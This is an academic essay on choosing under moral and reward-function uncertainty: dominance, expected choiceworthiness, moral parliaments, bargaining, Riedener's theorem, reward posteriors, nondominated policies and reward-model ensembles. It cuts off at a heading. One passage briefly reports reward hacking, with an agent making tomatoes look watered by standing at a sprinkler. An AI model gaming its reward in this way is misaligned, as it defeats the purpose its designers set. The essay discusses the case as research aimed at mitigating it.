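The dominance principle does not apply if even one theory conflicts with the others, however little credence that theory has. Tarsney is sympathetic to the view that every claim other than a logical truth or falsehood should have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. As he notes, this means giving some credence even to the claim that torturing babies for fun is obligatory. Anyone who holds this view will find a conflicting theory for almost every choice, so they can use dominance only if they first exclude theories that are too improbable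 to take seriously.

### Methods that decide more

**My Favourite Theory** follows the theory with the highest credence, so Raphael treats Martha. It needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake under the other theories. It can also violate dominance. If Martha were not there, the human-only theory would rank treating Baldwin and doing nothing equally, so Raphael could leave Baldwin in pain even though the inclusive theory gives him a strong reason to help and no theory gives him a reason not to. The method also depends on how he counts theories. If he splits the human-only theory into two versions with 30% credence each, the inclusive theory becomes his favourite.

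**Expected choiceworthiness** is expected value with moral theories in place of reward functions. If both columns use the same scale, treating Martha scores 7.6, splitting the pill 11.4 and treating Baldwin 12, so Raphael treats Baldwin. Halving every number in the inclusive column would make splitting the pill the best option, and dividing them by ten instead would make treating Martha the best.

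Tarsney proposes setting the scale using the theories' content. For example, the two theories may agree about why Martha's headache matters and disagree only about whether Baldwin's pain matters too. Relieving the headache should then be worth the same under both, which means multiplying the inclusive column by 2.5 and makes the case for treating Baldwin much stronger. Theories with less in common, such as Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, may have no shared value that could set the scale.

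In the **moral parliament**, proposed by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence, negotiate, and then vote. Under simple majority voting, the 60 human-only delegates would always win. Toby Newberry and Ord, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), therefore consider a rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without an agreement, Raphael would have a 60% chance of treating Martha and a 40% chance of treating Baldwin. This lottery is worth 6 under the human-only theory and 14.4 under the inclusive one. Splitting the pill is worth more under both theories, at 7 and 18 respectively, so both groups of delegates should agree to it.

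**Bargaining** replaces the debate with a formula. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt study this approach in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. One version, a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, raises each theory's gain over a default to the power of the theory's credence, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the highest score. With doing nothing as the default, splitting the pill scores 7^0.6 × 18^0.4 ≈ 10.2, treating Martha scores 6.9 and treating Baldwin scores 0. Rescaling a theory multiplies every score by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. The choice does depend on the default. If Raphael would otherwise treat Martha, no other option is a gain under the human-only theory, so bargaining still has him treat Martha.

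Neither theory ranks splitting the pill first, but that is not a reason to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a similar case by Frank Jackson in which the uncertainty is about facts. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will partly cure it, or with one of two other drugs. One is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she is certain it is not the best one.

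### Riedener's theorem

Riedener argues for expected choiceworthiness with a theorem that uses unanimity as a premise. He limits it to theories about how good outcomes are, and he doubts that it extends to every theory of right and wrong. He uses the term "m-value" for how good an option is in light of a person's uncertainty about both the facts and moral value. The theorem has three conditions:

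- Each theory's ranking of lotteries satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are transitivity, completeness, independence and continuity.
- The ranking by m-value satisfies the same axioms.
- The ranking by m-value satisfies a Pareto condition, which is the strong Pareto principle applied to theories with positive credence instead of to people.

The argument resembles Harsanyi's theorem about people and has four steps.

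1. Treat each pair of a theory and an outcome as a possible result. Treating Martha is then a lottery with a 60% chance of "the human-only theory is true and Martha is treated" and a 40% chance of "the inclusive theory is true and Martha is treated".
2. The ranking by m-value satisfies the axioms, so there is a function u(theory, outcome) whose expected value represents it.
3. By the Pareto condition, u must rank lotteries under each theory as the theory itself does. It can therefore differ from the theory's own utility function only by a positive factor and an added constant.
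4. Riedener defines comparisons between theories through u. Two differences in value are equally large if they count equally towards m-value. With this definition, an option's m-value is its expected value across the theories.

Comparisons between theories therefore follow from the theorem and need not be assumed. Suppose Raphael judges that, given his uncertainty, treating Martha is exactly as good as treating Baldwin. If one unit under the inclusive theory is worth k units under the human-only theory, then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4k = 0.4 × 30k, so k is about 0.58. Splitting the pill is then worth 8.4, compared with 6.9 for either other option, so Raphael is committed to splitting it.

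Andrew Sepielli objects that this kind of definition assumes the method it is meant to support. Riedener replies that the axioms themselves exclude My Favourite Theory and aversion to moral risk, and that the definition excludes only the one remaining rival, a rule that gives some theories constant extra weight beyond their credence.

### Which premise to give up

A defender of unanimity cannot give up the Pareto condition, because it contains the dominance principle. Riedener also finds the Pareto condition easier to defend for theories than for people, because the objection from equality applies only to people.

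Independence does not conflict with unanimity either. But it excludes a moderate aversion to moral risk, such as ranking options by the square root of their value under each theory, averaged across theories. Suppose x is worth 0 under one theory and 31 under another, y is worth 30 and 0, and the theories are equally likely. This rule ranks x slightly above y, but it ranks a coin toss between them well above x, because the toss is worth about 15 under both theories. That violates independence, which implies that replacing a half chance of x with a half chance of something worse cannot be an improvement.

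Continuity is mainly a problem for versions of My Favourite Theory repaired by adding the Pareto condition. Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) describes a case with two theories, the favourite with a credence of two-thirds and the other with one-third. The favourite theory ranks a and b equally and both above c, while the other ranks a above b and b equally with c. The repaired method ranks a above b and b above c. But the favourite theory ranks any lottery between a and c below b, however small the chance of c, so the repaired method does too, which violates continuity.

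Riedener considers the remaining axiom, completeness, the weakest. Some theories leave some options unranked. Even if every theory ranked all options, a gain in beauty under a theory that values beauty may have no exact equivalent in welfare under a theory that values welfare. He therefore proves a second theorem without completeness, using slightly different versions of the other axioms. It replaces the single function u with a utility set, and the ranking by m-value is the unanimity ordering over that set.

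For Raphael, this amounts to a range of values for k:

| Range of k | What the ranking settles |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | Treat Baldwin |
| 0.6 to 3 | Treating Martha is worst of the three; splitting the pill and treating Baldwin are unranked |
| Any positive number | Only that all three are better than doing nothing |

The last row is the unanimity ordering over the two theories themselves. A defender of unanimity must therefore reject any limit on how large or small k can be, as well as the claim that it has an exact value. Riedener thinks this goes too far, because people make judgments that imply such limits without much difficulty. He expects that most people who are unsure whether equality matters would still prefer an equal distribution of welfare to a grossly unequal one with very slightly more total welfare. A theory that counts only total welfare ranks the unequal distribution higher,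 so unanimity does not support this preference. Anyone who has the preference accepts some limit on how the theories compare, even if they cannot give a number.

### Theories that disagree about risk

In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen presents a counterexample to maximising expected moral value that depends on attitudes to risk. A simple case shows how a conflict with dominance can arise. Suppose two theories both measure an outcome's value by the number of lives saved. One is risk-neutral, while the other is risk-averse and ranks lotteries by the average square root of the number saved. A rescuer can save 10 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 20 or nobody.

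The neutral theory ranks the two options equally. The cautious theory ranks the certain rescue higher, since √10 is about 3.2 and half of √20 is about 2.2. Dominance therefore favours the certain rescue. But both theories assign the same value to every outcome, and if the rescuer goes by the expected number of lives saved, both options score 10. If the neutral theory were slightly cautious too, going by expected lives saved could favour a gamble that both theories rank lower.

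Riedener avoids the conflict by defining an outcome's value as whatever quantity a theory's ranking of lotteries maximises on average. Saving n people is then worth √n under the cautious theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes an outcome's choiceworthiness from its utility, so an outcome twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility.

The drawback is that the two theories no longer seem to agree about the value of lives. If saving one person is worth 1 under both, saving 100 is worth 100 under the neutral theory and 10 under the cautious one. If the rescuer rescales the cautious theory so that saving 100 people has the same value under both, saving one person is worth ten times as much under the cautious theory as under the neutral one, so no scale makes the theories agree on both values. Nissan-Rozen concludes that comparisons of value between theories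 are meaningless, which would leave hedging without a basis. Riedener can reply that the theories agreed only about sure outcomes, and that his definition was never meant to preserve that agreement under risk.

### Agents that vote between theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained reinforcement learning agents to act on several moral theories at once. They used small grid worlds based on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent intervenes at the cost of fewer lives. They wrote each theory by hand as a reward function. The utilitarian function counted every death, while the deontological one counted only harm that the agent caused. They then varied the credence in each theory and the number of people at risk.

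They compared two voting methods. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget proportional to its credence and learns how to spend it on votes for or against actions. In variance voting, the agent rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same spread, then adds the values up, weighted by credence.

When there was only one decision, Nash voting followed the theory with more credence regardless of how many lives were at stake, whereas variance voting responded to that number. In another grid world, the agent could push a man in front of the trolley or divert it towards a smaller group. The deontological function penalised diverting less than pushing. Variance voting could choose diverting as a compromise, but Nash voting did not.

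Sequences of decisions created another problem, because standard Q-learning estimates each theory's values as if that theory alone would determine every later action, although the other theories' votes also affect those actions. Ecoffet and Lehman instead used a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes.

Equalising the spread of each theory's values puts them on a common scale, but that scale depends on the available options. Under variance voting, Raphael splits the pill. Suppose he could also hurt Baldwin, and that doing so is worth 0 under the human-only theory and, say, −100 under the inclusive one. The inclusive theory's values would then have a much wider spread, so rescaling would shrink its differences between the other options, and Raphael would treat Martha instead. Hurting Baldwin is dominated by every other option, so it is odd that adding it changes his choice.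 The experiments show that agents can learn to act on several theories at once, but the choice of scale needs a separate justification.

### Credences that change with the action

In all these methods, a theory has the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, drop this assumption and find that an agent may choose an action that every theory ranks below another available action. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room, but not both. The country is under blockade, so many diabetics may die without the insulin.

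FROBO has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which assesses each action by its consequences. It has 40% credence in two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows moral rules where they apply and otherwise calculates consequences. The left room has a value of 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and the values are 4 and 3 under the two-level theory, so the left room is better under both.

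FROBO has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence behind any calculated value by 0.1. This reduces every credence except the one behind the two-level theory's value for the right room, because that value comes from a rule about saving lives. They then rescale the credences for each room to sum to one.

| Room | Act utilitarian credence and value | Two-level credence and value | Score |
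|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60%, 1 | 40%, 4 | 2.2 |
| Right | 13%, 0 | 87%, 3 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes to the right room, which violates even the weak Pareto principle. With the original credences for both rooms, the right room would have scored only 1.2.

Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the left room's score depends mostly on the theory that gives low numbers, and the right room's on the theory that gives high ones.

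The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not fully justify FROBO's choice. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values changes neither its ranking of the rooms nor the gap between them, yet the left room would then score 1 and the right room 0, so FROBO would go left. When credences are fixed, adding a constant to a theory's values never affects the choice. Here the choice depends on the absolute level of each theory's values, which is even harder to compare between theories than the size of a gain. The example is also consistent with Riedener's Pareto condition, which applies only to options with the same credences in the theories. FROBO's difficulty is that it predicts consequences badly, and it could correct for that directly by giving its predictions less extreme probabilities. If both theories still favoured the left room after that correction, it is hard to see why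 FROBO should go right.

### Objectives that stay partial

Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single complete objective at all. He relied on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy a set of conditions that each seem compelling. A simple case has this structure:

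- Population A has 1,000 people with excellent lives, at welfare level 100.
- Population A+ has the same people and a million others whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1.
- Population Z has as many people as A+, all at level 2.

A+ seems at least as good as A, because the extra lives are worth living and harm nobody. Z seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare and distributes it equally. But A seems better than Z, in which every life is barely worth living. No transitive ranking can satisfy all three judgments.

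Eckersley proposed giving systems uncertain objectives instead, either as a partial ranking or as a probability distribution over complete rankings. He also proved lower bounds on how much uncertainty the impossibility theorems require. In this case, every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgments, so whatever probabilities a system gives the rankings, at least one judgment has at least a one-third chance of being wrong.

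The argument assumes that each of the conflicting judgments deserves some weight. A philosopher who thinks one of them is mistaken can reject it and keep a complete ranking. Total utilitarians do this when they accept that Z is better than A.

Unanimity gives little help to someone who finds all three judgments credible. Giving up one judgment and keeping the other two produces one of three rankings, from best to worst: A, Z, A+; A+, A, Z; or Z, A+, A. Each judgment holds in two of these rankings and fails in the third, so unanimity ranks none of the three populations above another. It would still rank Z below a population of the same people at level 3, since none of the three judgments gives a reason to object to that improvement.

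## Dominance across a learned posterior over rewards

A posterior over rewards is a probability distribution over complete rankings, one of the two forms that Eckersley proposed for uncertain objectives. A developer can derive the other form, a partial ranking, by keeping only the comparisons on which the candidate functions agree. The meaning of agreement was clear with three candidates, but a learned posterior usually covers infinitely many functions, most of them very improbable, so the developer has to decide how much of the distribution must agree.

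### Four kinds of dominance

"Dominance across the posterior" can mean any of the following:

- **Dominance over the support:** x dominates y when the utility set is the whole support, which contains every function that the posterior does not rule out.
- **Dominance over a credible set:** the developer chooses a set of functions that holds, say, 95% of the probability and ignores the rest. x must then dominate y within that set.
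- **Threshold dominance:** the probability that x is better than y is at least, say, 95%. Different functions can supply the 95% for different pairs.
- **Stochastic dominance:** for every number t, x is at least as likely as y to be worth t or more, and for some t it is more likely.

In the assistant's choice between A and B, B is better under r₁ and r₂, which together have 80% of the credence, and worse under r₃, so neither option dominates the other over the full support. B dominates A over the credible set {r₁, r₂} and passes the threshold test at any threshold up to 80%. B does not stochastically dominate A, because A is certain to be worth at least 1 and B has only an 80% chance of that.

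Stochastic dominance ignores which reward function produces which value. Suppose two functions are equally credible, and x is worth 3 under the first and 1 under the second, while y is worth 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Each option has an even chance of being worth 1, but x's other possible value is 3 and y's is only 2, so x stochastically dominates y even though the second function prefers y. The test compares a 3 under one function with a 2 under the other, so it needs both functions to be on a common scale. If the second function's values are doubled, x is worth 3 or 2 and y is worth 1 or 4, and neither dominates. The example of the lawyer and the poet did not have this problem because a single ranking covered all the possible outcomes.

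Threshold dominance needs no common scale, but it can produce cycles. Suppose there are 20 options and 20 equally likely reward functions. The first function ranks the options in the order 1, 2, …, 20, the second in the order 2, 3, …, 20, 1, and so on. Each option then beats the next with 95% probability, and option 20 beats option 1 with the same probability. Dominance over the support or over a fixed credible set never cycles, because each requires unanimity among a fixed set of functions.

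### Why a Gaussian posterior ranks nothing

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the posterior over the weights is Gaussian. The difference D = r(x) − r(y) then has a normal distribution with some mean m and standard deviation s. If s is positive, the probability that y is better is

P(D < 0) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(z) lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every finite z, so D has a positive probability of being negative and, by the same reasoning, of being positive. Some function in the support therefore prefers x and another prefers y, and the two are incomparable. This holds for every pair whose difference has any variance at all. If m is ten times s, the probability that y is better is below one in 10²², but neither option dominates over the support.

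A flight that costs 2 dollars and takes 5 hours should dominate one that costs 3 dollars and takes 6 hours, and it does if every candidate reward function penalises both money and time. But a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to weights under which Alice enjoys paying more, so neither flight dominates the other.

If the learner uses one of the usual models of noisy choice, more data does not change the partial ranking given by dominance over the support. Both the model of a noisy demonstrator and the Bradley–Terry model give every possible choice a positive probability under every reward function. Bayes' rule can therefore make a candidate reward function very improbable, but it can't reduce its probability to zero. After any finite amount of data, the posterior has the same support as the prior, so the reward functions in it agree on the same comparisons as before.

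A learner can instead treat answers as strict constraints. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli call this kind of feedback a hard preference. If Alice picks y over x, the learner deletes every reward function that ranks x higher. As answers accumulate and fewer functions remain, dominance can rank more pairs of options, but a single mistaken answer can delete the function that describes Alice.

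### Unanimity among samples

In practice developers rarely check the whole support. They draw a few functions from the posterior, or train an ensemble as a rough substitute, and check whether those agree. If the draws are independent, all k of them favour x with probability Φ(m/s)ᵏ:

| m/s | 1 draw | 5 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
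| 2 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In a row with m/s = 1, the posterior gives x an 84% chance of being better. With five draws, x will be better in all of them 42% of the time, and with 20 draws, only 3% of the time. With enough draws, unanimity almost always fails, even though the evidence about x and y is the same.

Small samples can also agree by chance. When m is 0, the posterior gives each option an even chance of being better, but five independent draws will still all favor the same option one time in 16. An assistant that compares thousands of pairs with an ensemble of five will find many such rankings. Real ensembles may agree more often than independent draws, since their members are trained on the same comparisons and can make the same mistakes.

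Unanimity among k draws acts as a noisy threshold on the probability that x is better. All the draws are more likely than not to favour x when that probability exceeds 2^(−1/k), which is 87% for five draws and 97% for 20. A developer who wants a threshold can set one directly and use the draws to estimate the probability. More draws then make the estimate more accurate without making the rule stricter. With 1,000 independent draws and a true probability of 95%, the estimate will usually be within about 1.5 percentage points.

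### Thresholds and credible sets

A credible set of 95% sounds as demanding as a threshold of 95%, but it is usually much stricter. For a Gaussian posterior, the usual credible set is an ellipsoid around the mean. It contains the weights w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − ŵ) ≤ c

where ŵ is the mean of the posterior, Σ is its covariance and c is just large enough for the set to hold 95% of the probability. Within this set, the lowest value of the difference between x and y is m − s√c. So x dominates y over the set when m/s is at least √c, and c grows with the number of weights:

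| Number of unknown weights | m/s needed for the 95% credible set | m/s needed for a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 1.64 |

With ten weights, the credible set ranks x above y only if the probability that y is better is below about one in 100,000. In return, it gives a joint guarantee, because the true weights are in the set with 95% probability, and if they are, every ranking the set produces is correct. A threshold guarantees each ranking separately, so an assistant that makes 100 comparisons that only just pass a 95% threshold should expect about five to be wrong.

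The developer also has to specify which reward functions make up the 95%. In the assistant example, {r₁, r₂} and {r₁, r₃} each hold at least 70% of the credence, but B dominates A over one set, while the other leaves A and B unranked. A natural convention is to choose the most probable functions first, which here selects {r₁, r₂}.

Bajgar and colleagues apply a threshold to a whole policy instead of to pairs. They want a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ that the policy's regret is no more than ε. One way to meet this target is to limit the loss in each state to (1 − γ)ε. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 10, the policy may lose at most 1 per step, and the discounted losses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to at most 10. While learning, their system uses a different policy, which picks the action most likely to be optimal in each state, to find states where another demonstration would be informative. That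 rule would be a poor final policy when some actions are near duplicates. Suppose a has a 40% chance of being best and two almost identical actions have 30% each. The rule picks a, although either of the others may well have a 60% chance of beating it.

Any probability threshold allows unlikely losses of any size. At an 80% threshold, B ranks above doing nothing whether the loss under r₃ is 1 or 1,000. Bajgar and colleagues' rule measures regret in reward units, but once the chance that regret exceeds ε is below δ, the size of the excess makes no difference.

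### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons of answers to the same prompt identify only the differences between scores. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives each difference as

r(y) − r(y′) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that people pick y.

Adding a constant to one reward function can change which option maximin chooses, but it does not affect dominance, which depends only on differences in reward within each function. The data do not determine these constants, so a developer who takes the lowest score in an ensemble has to set each model's zero point some other way, for example by subtracting its score for a reference answer.

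Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity about the reward function harmless when it does not affect the intended use. If that use is to compare x with y, the ambiguity is harmless when every reward function compatible with the data ranks them the same way. A given kind of data can therefore settle exactly the comparisons on which these functions are unanimous.

Comparisons that involve a new environment often fail this test. Suppose a step in a warehouse leads to a wet or a dry floor with equal probability. A reward function that gives 2 for either result has the same expected reward as one that gives 1,002 for the wet floor and −998 for the dry floor, so no number of demonstrations in that warehouse can distinguish them. In a warehouse where the step always leads to a dry floor, the first function gives 2 and the second gives −998. The gap here is 1,000, but other functions that fit the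 demonstrations equally well can make it arbitrarily large.

Unlimited disagreement of this kind is a serious problem for minimax regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) favours that rule because, unlike maximising expected value under a prior, it bounds the worst possible loss. But in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the worst-case loss over the feasible set is infinite unless the rewards are confined to a bounded set. Rescaling alone can cause this. If a demonstrator's policy is optimal under r, it is also optimal under 100r and 1,000r, so all three functions are in the feasible set. A new policy that loses 1 under r loses 100 and 1,000 under the others. Because the scale has no upper limit, any policy that is suboptimal under some function in the set has an infinite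 worst-case loss.

Dominance does not depend on the scale of the reward functions, because multiplying a function by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies. Regret does depend on scale, so a developer who wants to minimise it has to bound the rewards, for example between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli point out that it is unclear what bias these bounds introduce. The bounds also distort averages, because treating every reward function within them as equally likely makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

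A prior that treats rewards evenly can still favor some policies over others. Suppose a robot can turn left and collect reward a, or turn right and choose between two doors with rewards b and c. Each reward is independently and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Turning left is best when a is the highest of the three, which has probability 1/3. But a complete policy also specifies which door to choose if the robot is on the right, so this 1/3 is split between two policies. "Left, but door b if on the right" and "left, but door c if on the right" are each optimal with probability 1/6, while "right, then door b" and "right, then door c" are each optimal with probability 1/3. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat policies evenly and then plan with the average of the compatible rewards. This removes one bias, although treating all policies evenly is also an assumption about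 what people are likely to want.

Once the rewards have a bounded range, a developer can measure how much the remaining ambiguity matters. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli use the term "uninformativeness" for the lowest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve. In the flight example, suppose the penalties per dollar and per hour add up to 10 and each is between 1 and 9. The largest regrets are then:

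| Flight | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | 64 |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | 29 |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | 38 |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | 64 |

No flight dominates another, and the uninformativeness is 29. If Alice can accept a loss of 30, the assistant can book the 2-dollar flight without knowing more. If she can accept a loss of only 10, no flight is safe enough, and the assistant needs more information or a weaker guarantee. Choosing randomly between the two middle flights, with a 4/7 chance of picking the 2-dollar one, lowers the largest expected regret only to about 19.

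### Single actions and whole policies

Dominance between single actions is misleading because an action's value usually depends on what the agent does next. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 5 or enter a room with two buttons. Under r₁ the first button is worth 10 and the second −10, and under r₂ the values are reversed.

The Q-value of entering the room is 10 under both functions, because each calculation assumes that the agent will then press the button that is better under that function. Entering appears to dominate the certain reward. But an agent that is still unsure which function is right cannot follow both plans. Its actual policies are worth:

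| Policy | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain reward | 5 | 5 |
| Enter, press the first button | 10 | −10 |
| Enter, press the second button | −10 | 10 |

None of these dominates another, and with equal credences the certain reward has the highest expected value. The dominance between actions holds only if the agent will learn which reward function is right before it presses a button. Ecoffet and Lehman had the same problem when training agents to act on several moral theories.

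Comparing actions one at a time can also miss dominance between policies. Suppose an agent faces two choices in a row, each with the option of doing nothing. The first action is worth (3, −1) and the second (−1, 3). Neither dominates doing nothing, so an agent that defaults to doing nothing at each step refuses both. Taking both is worth (2, 2), which dominates refusing both. The agent can find this only by comparing complete plans.

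### Computing undominated policies

The number of policies grows quickly with the number of states and actions. With five actions and seven states, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 policies that choose one action in each state, not counting random mixtures. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives a way to find the nondominated policies without listing them all.

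A policy's occupancy frequencies, f(s, a), give the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. The policy's value is the sum of f(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the reward. The feasible rewards form a bounded set defined by linear constraints, such as "this state is worth at least as much as that one". A policy is nondominated if it is optimal under at least one reward in the set.

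That definition is closer to Levi's E-admissibility than to maximality, but the two nearly coincide here because the agent can randomise between policies.

The algorithm, πWitness, builds the collection of nondominated policies as follows:

1. It picks any feasible reward and computes an optimal policy for it.
2. It takes a policy already in the collection and changes it slightly, so that the agent takes a different first action in some state and then follows the old policy.
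3. It searches for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats everything in the collection. This is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.
4. If it finds such a reward, it computes an optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the collection.
5. It stops when no change to any policy in the collection leads to a new reward.

Regan and Boutilier prove that the collection is then complete, because whenever a policy is missing, some change of this kind reveals a reward for which that policy is needed.

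The difficulty is that many policies can remain nondominated. In tests on 64-state problems, the average number of nondominated policies rose from about 2 with two reward dimensions to 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The average running time rose from about one second to more than 22 hours. The number of states had much less effect. With a two-dimensional reward, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from about 3 policies to 11. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) presents a faster search method, whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, but the method does not reduce that number.

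So the unanimity ordering may leave thousands of policies to choose from, even in a small problem. Regan and Boutilier use the list of these policies as a step towards computing minimax regret. A policy's regret is largest under the reward where another policy beats it by the most. That other policy is optimal under that reward, so it must be on the list, and a computer can find the largest regret by solving one small problem for each policy on the list.

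A partial list of nondominated policies is often enough. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add policies in the order that most reduces the remaining error. If the best policy on the list is within ε of the optimum under every feasible reward, the policy chosen using that list has a maximum regret within 2ε of the minimum. In one of their tests, 500 policies reduced the error to below 1% of its starting value. As a user's answers narrow the set of feasible rewards, some policies become dominated, and the program can replace them with others.

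Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use undominated policies to decide what to ask people. Their method starts with a handwritten reward function and learns a correction from comparisons between the behaviour that function produces and the behaviour of a reference policy. In one test environment, the handwritten function rewards tomatoes that look watered, and an agent can make them all look watered by standing at a sprinkler.

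In the theoretical version, a policy π stays in the undominated set if, for every rival π′,

m + γₜ · s ≥ 0

Here m is the estimated advantage of π over π′, s measures the uncertainty in that estimate, and γₜ sets the size of the confidence region. The condition fails only if π′ is better than π throughout the region, so it tests for dominance over an ellipsoid like the credible set above. The method compares the repaired function's policy with the reference policy if both are undominated and differ enough in uncertain respects. Otherwise it compares the two undominated policies about which there is the most uncertainty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on total regret for this version, assuming returns are linear in known features.

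Their experiments leave out the undominated set. The true rewards in most of the test environments are not linear, and the researchers consider such sets intractable for complex, non-linear rewards. The simplified method matched or beat the alternatives in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and tomato watering, using simulated rather than human preferences. Those results support repairing a handwritten reward this way, but they don't show that dominance between policies works at that scale. A chatbot's reward model is even less like the small linear problems for which anyone can compute the undominated set.

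### When the true reward is missing

Every kind of dominance here assumes that the posterior covers the true reward. Suppose all the assistant's candidate functions penalise only money and time, and it compares a flight of 2 dollars and 5 hours with one of 3 dollars and 6 hours. The first dominates, but it involves changing planes in the middle of the night, and Alice would gladly pay another dollar and spend another hour to avoid that. None of the candidate functions includes the change of planes, so their agreement is no evidence of how much it matters to her.

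More data can make the assistant more confident without making it right. Suppose it considers only two reward functions, which predict that Alice will pick y over x with probability 88% and 73%, but she is in fact indifferent. If she makes 20 choices that split evenly, the odds in favor of the 73% function rise by a factor of about 530. Both functions rank y higher, so no data could change that ranking. The better function predicts about 15 picks of y, and Alice made 10, so the assistant's developers could still find the problem by checking the predictions against her choices. They would need to do this separately, because a posterior only measures how well the candidates fit relative to each other.

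The model of how people choose can be wrong, as well as the list of candidate functions. The forced choices between incomparable answers that Benavoli and colleagues describe can cause this. Suppose the diner cannot rank the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. If the diner picks pie with cream over plain pie 88% of the time, the model scores pie with cream 2 points higher than plain pie, and predicts that the diner will also pick it over the sorbet 88% of the time. But the diner still cannot rank pie with cream against the sorbet, and may still pick each half the time. With enough data on the first two comparisons, the posterior on the third becomes very narrow, and pie with cream passes any threshold. None of the candidate functions can be right, because no single utility function describes the diner.

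A broader distribution offers some protection. When two sources of information conflict and each may have a few weights wrong, Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the distribution to include every combination that takes each weight from one source or the other. In the flight example, one source gives penalties of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other gives 9 per dollar and 1 per hour, so the distribution should also include (1, 1) and (9, 9). If the sources differ on ten features, there are 1,024 combinations. The broader distribution matters most when the agent moves to a new environment.

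A larger set of reward functions usually agrees on fewer pairs of options. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also want a distribution to preserve what the sources agree on. If both sources lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, most functions in the distribution should do so too, and the robot need not ask. They acknowledge that this fails if both sources are wrong about the same thing. A distribution that preserves the shared conclusion then turns the mistake into a unanimous ranking. But a distribution that allows for every possible shared mistake must include functions that reward dirty dishes, and the robot can then no longer rank using soap above leaving it out.

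## Experiments with pessimistic use of several reward models

When all the candidate reward functions share a mistake, their ranking is unanimous but wrong. Researchers have found several such mistakes while training language models. They trained several reward models and combined the scores pessimistically, so that disagreement about an answer lowers its score. They did not use the unanimity ordering itself because reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, which a partial ranking does not provide.

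### Two pessimistic scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two scores of this kind. Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the scores that k reward models give to the same answer.

- **Worst-case optimisation** uses the lowest score, min(R₁, …, Rₖ). This is maximin applied to one answer at a time.
- **Uncertainty-weighted optimisation** uses the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

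Suppose four of five reward models score one answer 3 and the fifth scores it −2, while all five score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. But its lowest score is −2, and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised score is 0. Both pessimistic rules therefore rank the second answer higher.

The two rules treat an unusually high score differently. If the five scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is again 2 and the variance 4, so the penalised score is again 0. An answer that gets 1 from every model has a penalised score of 1 and ranks higher, even though the first answer dominates it. The variance penalty can therefore reverse a unanimous ranking, whereas the minimum can at most turn it into a tie, as it does here.

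### One formula for both

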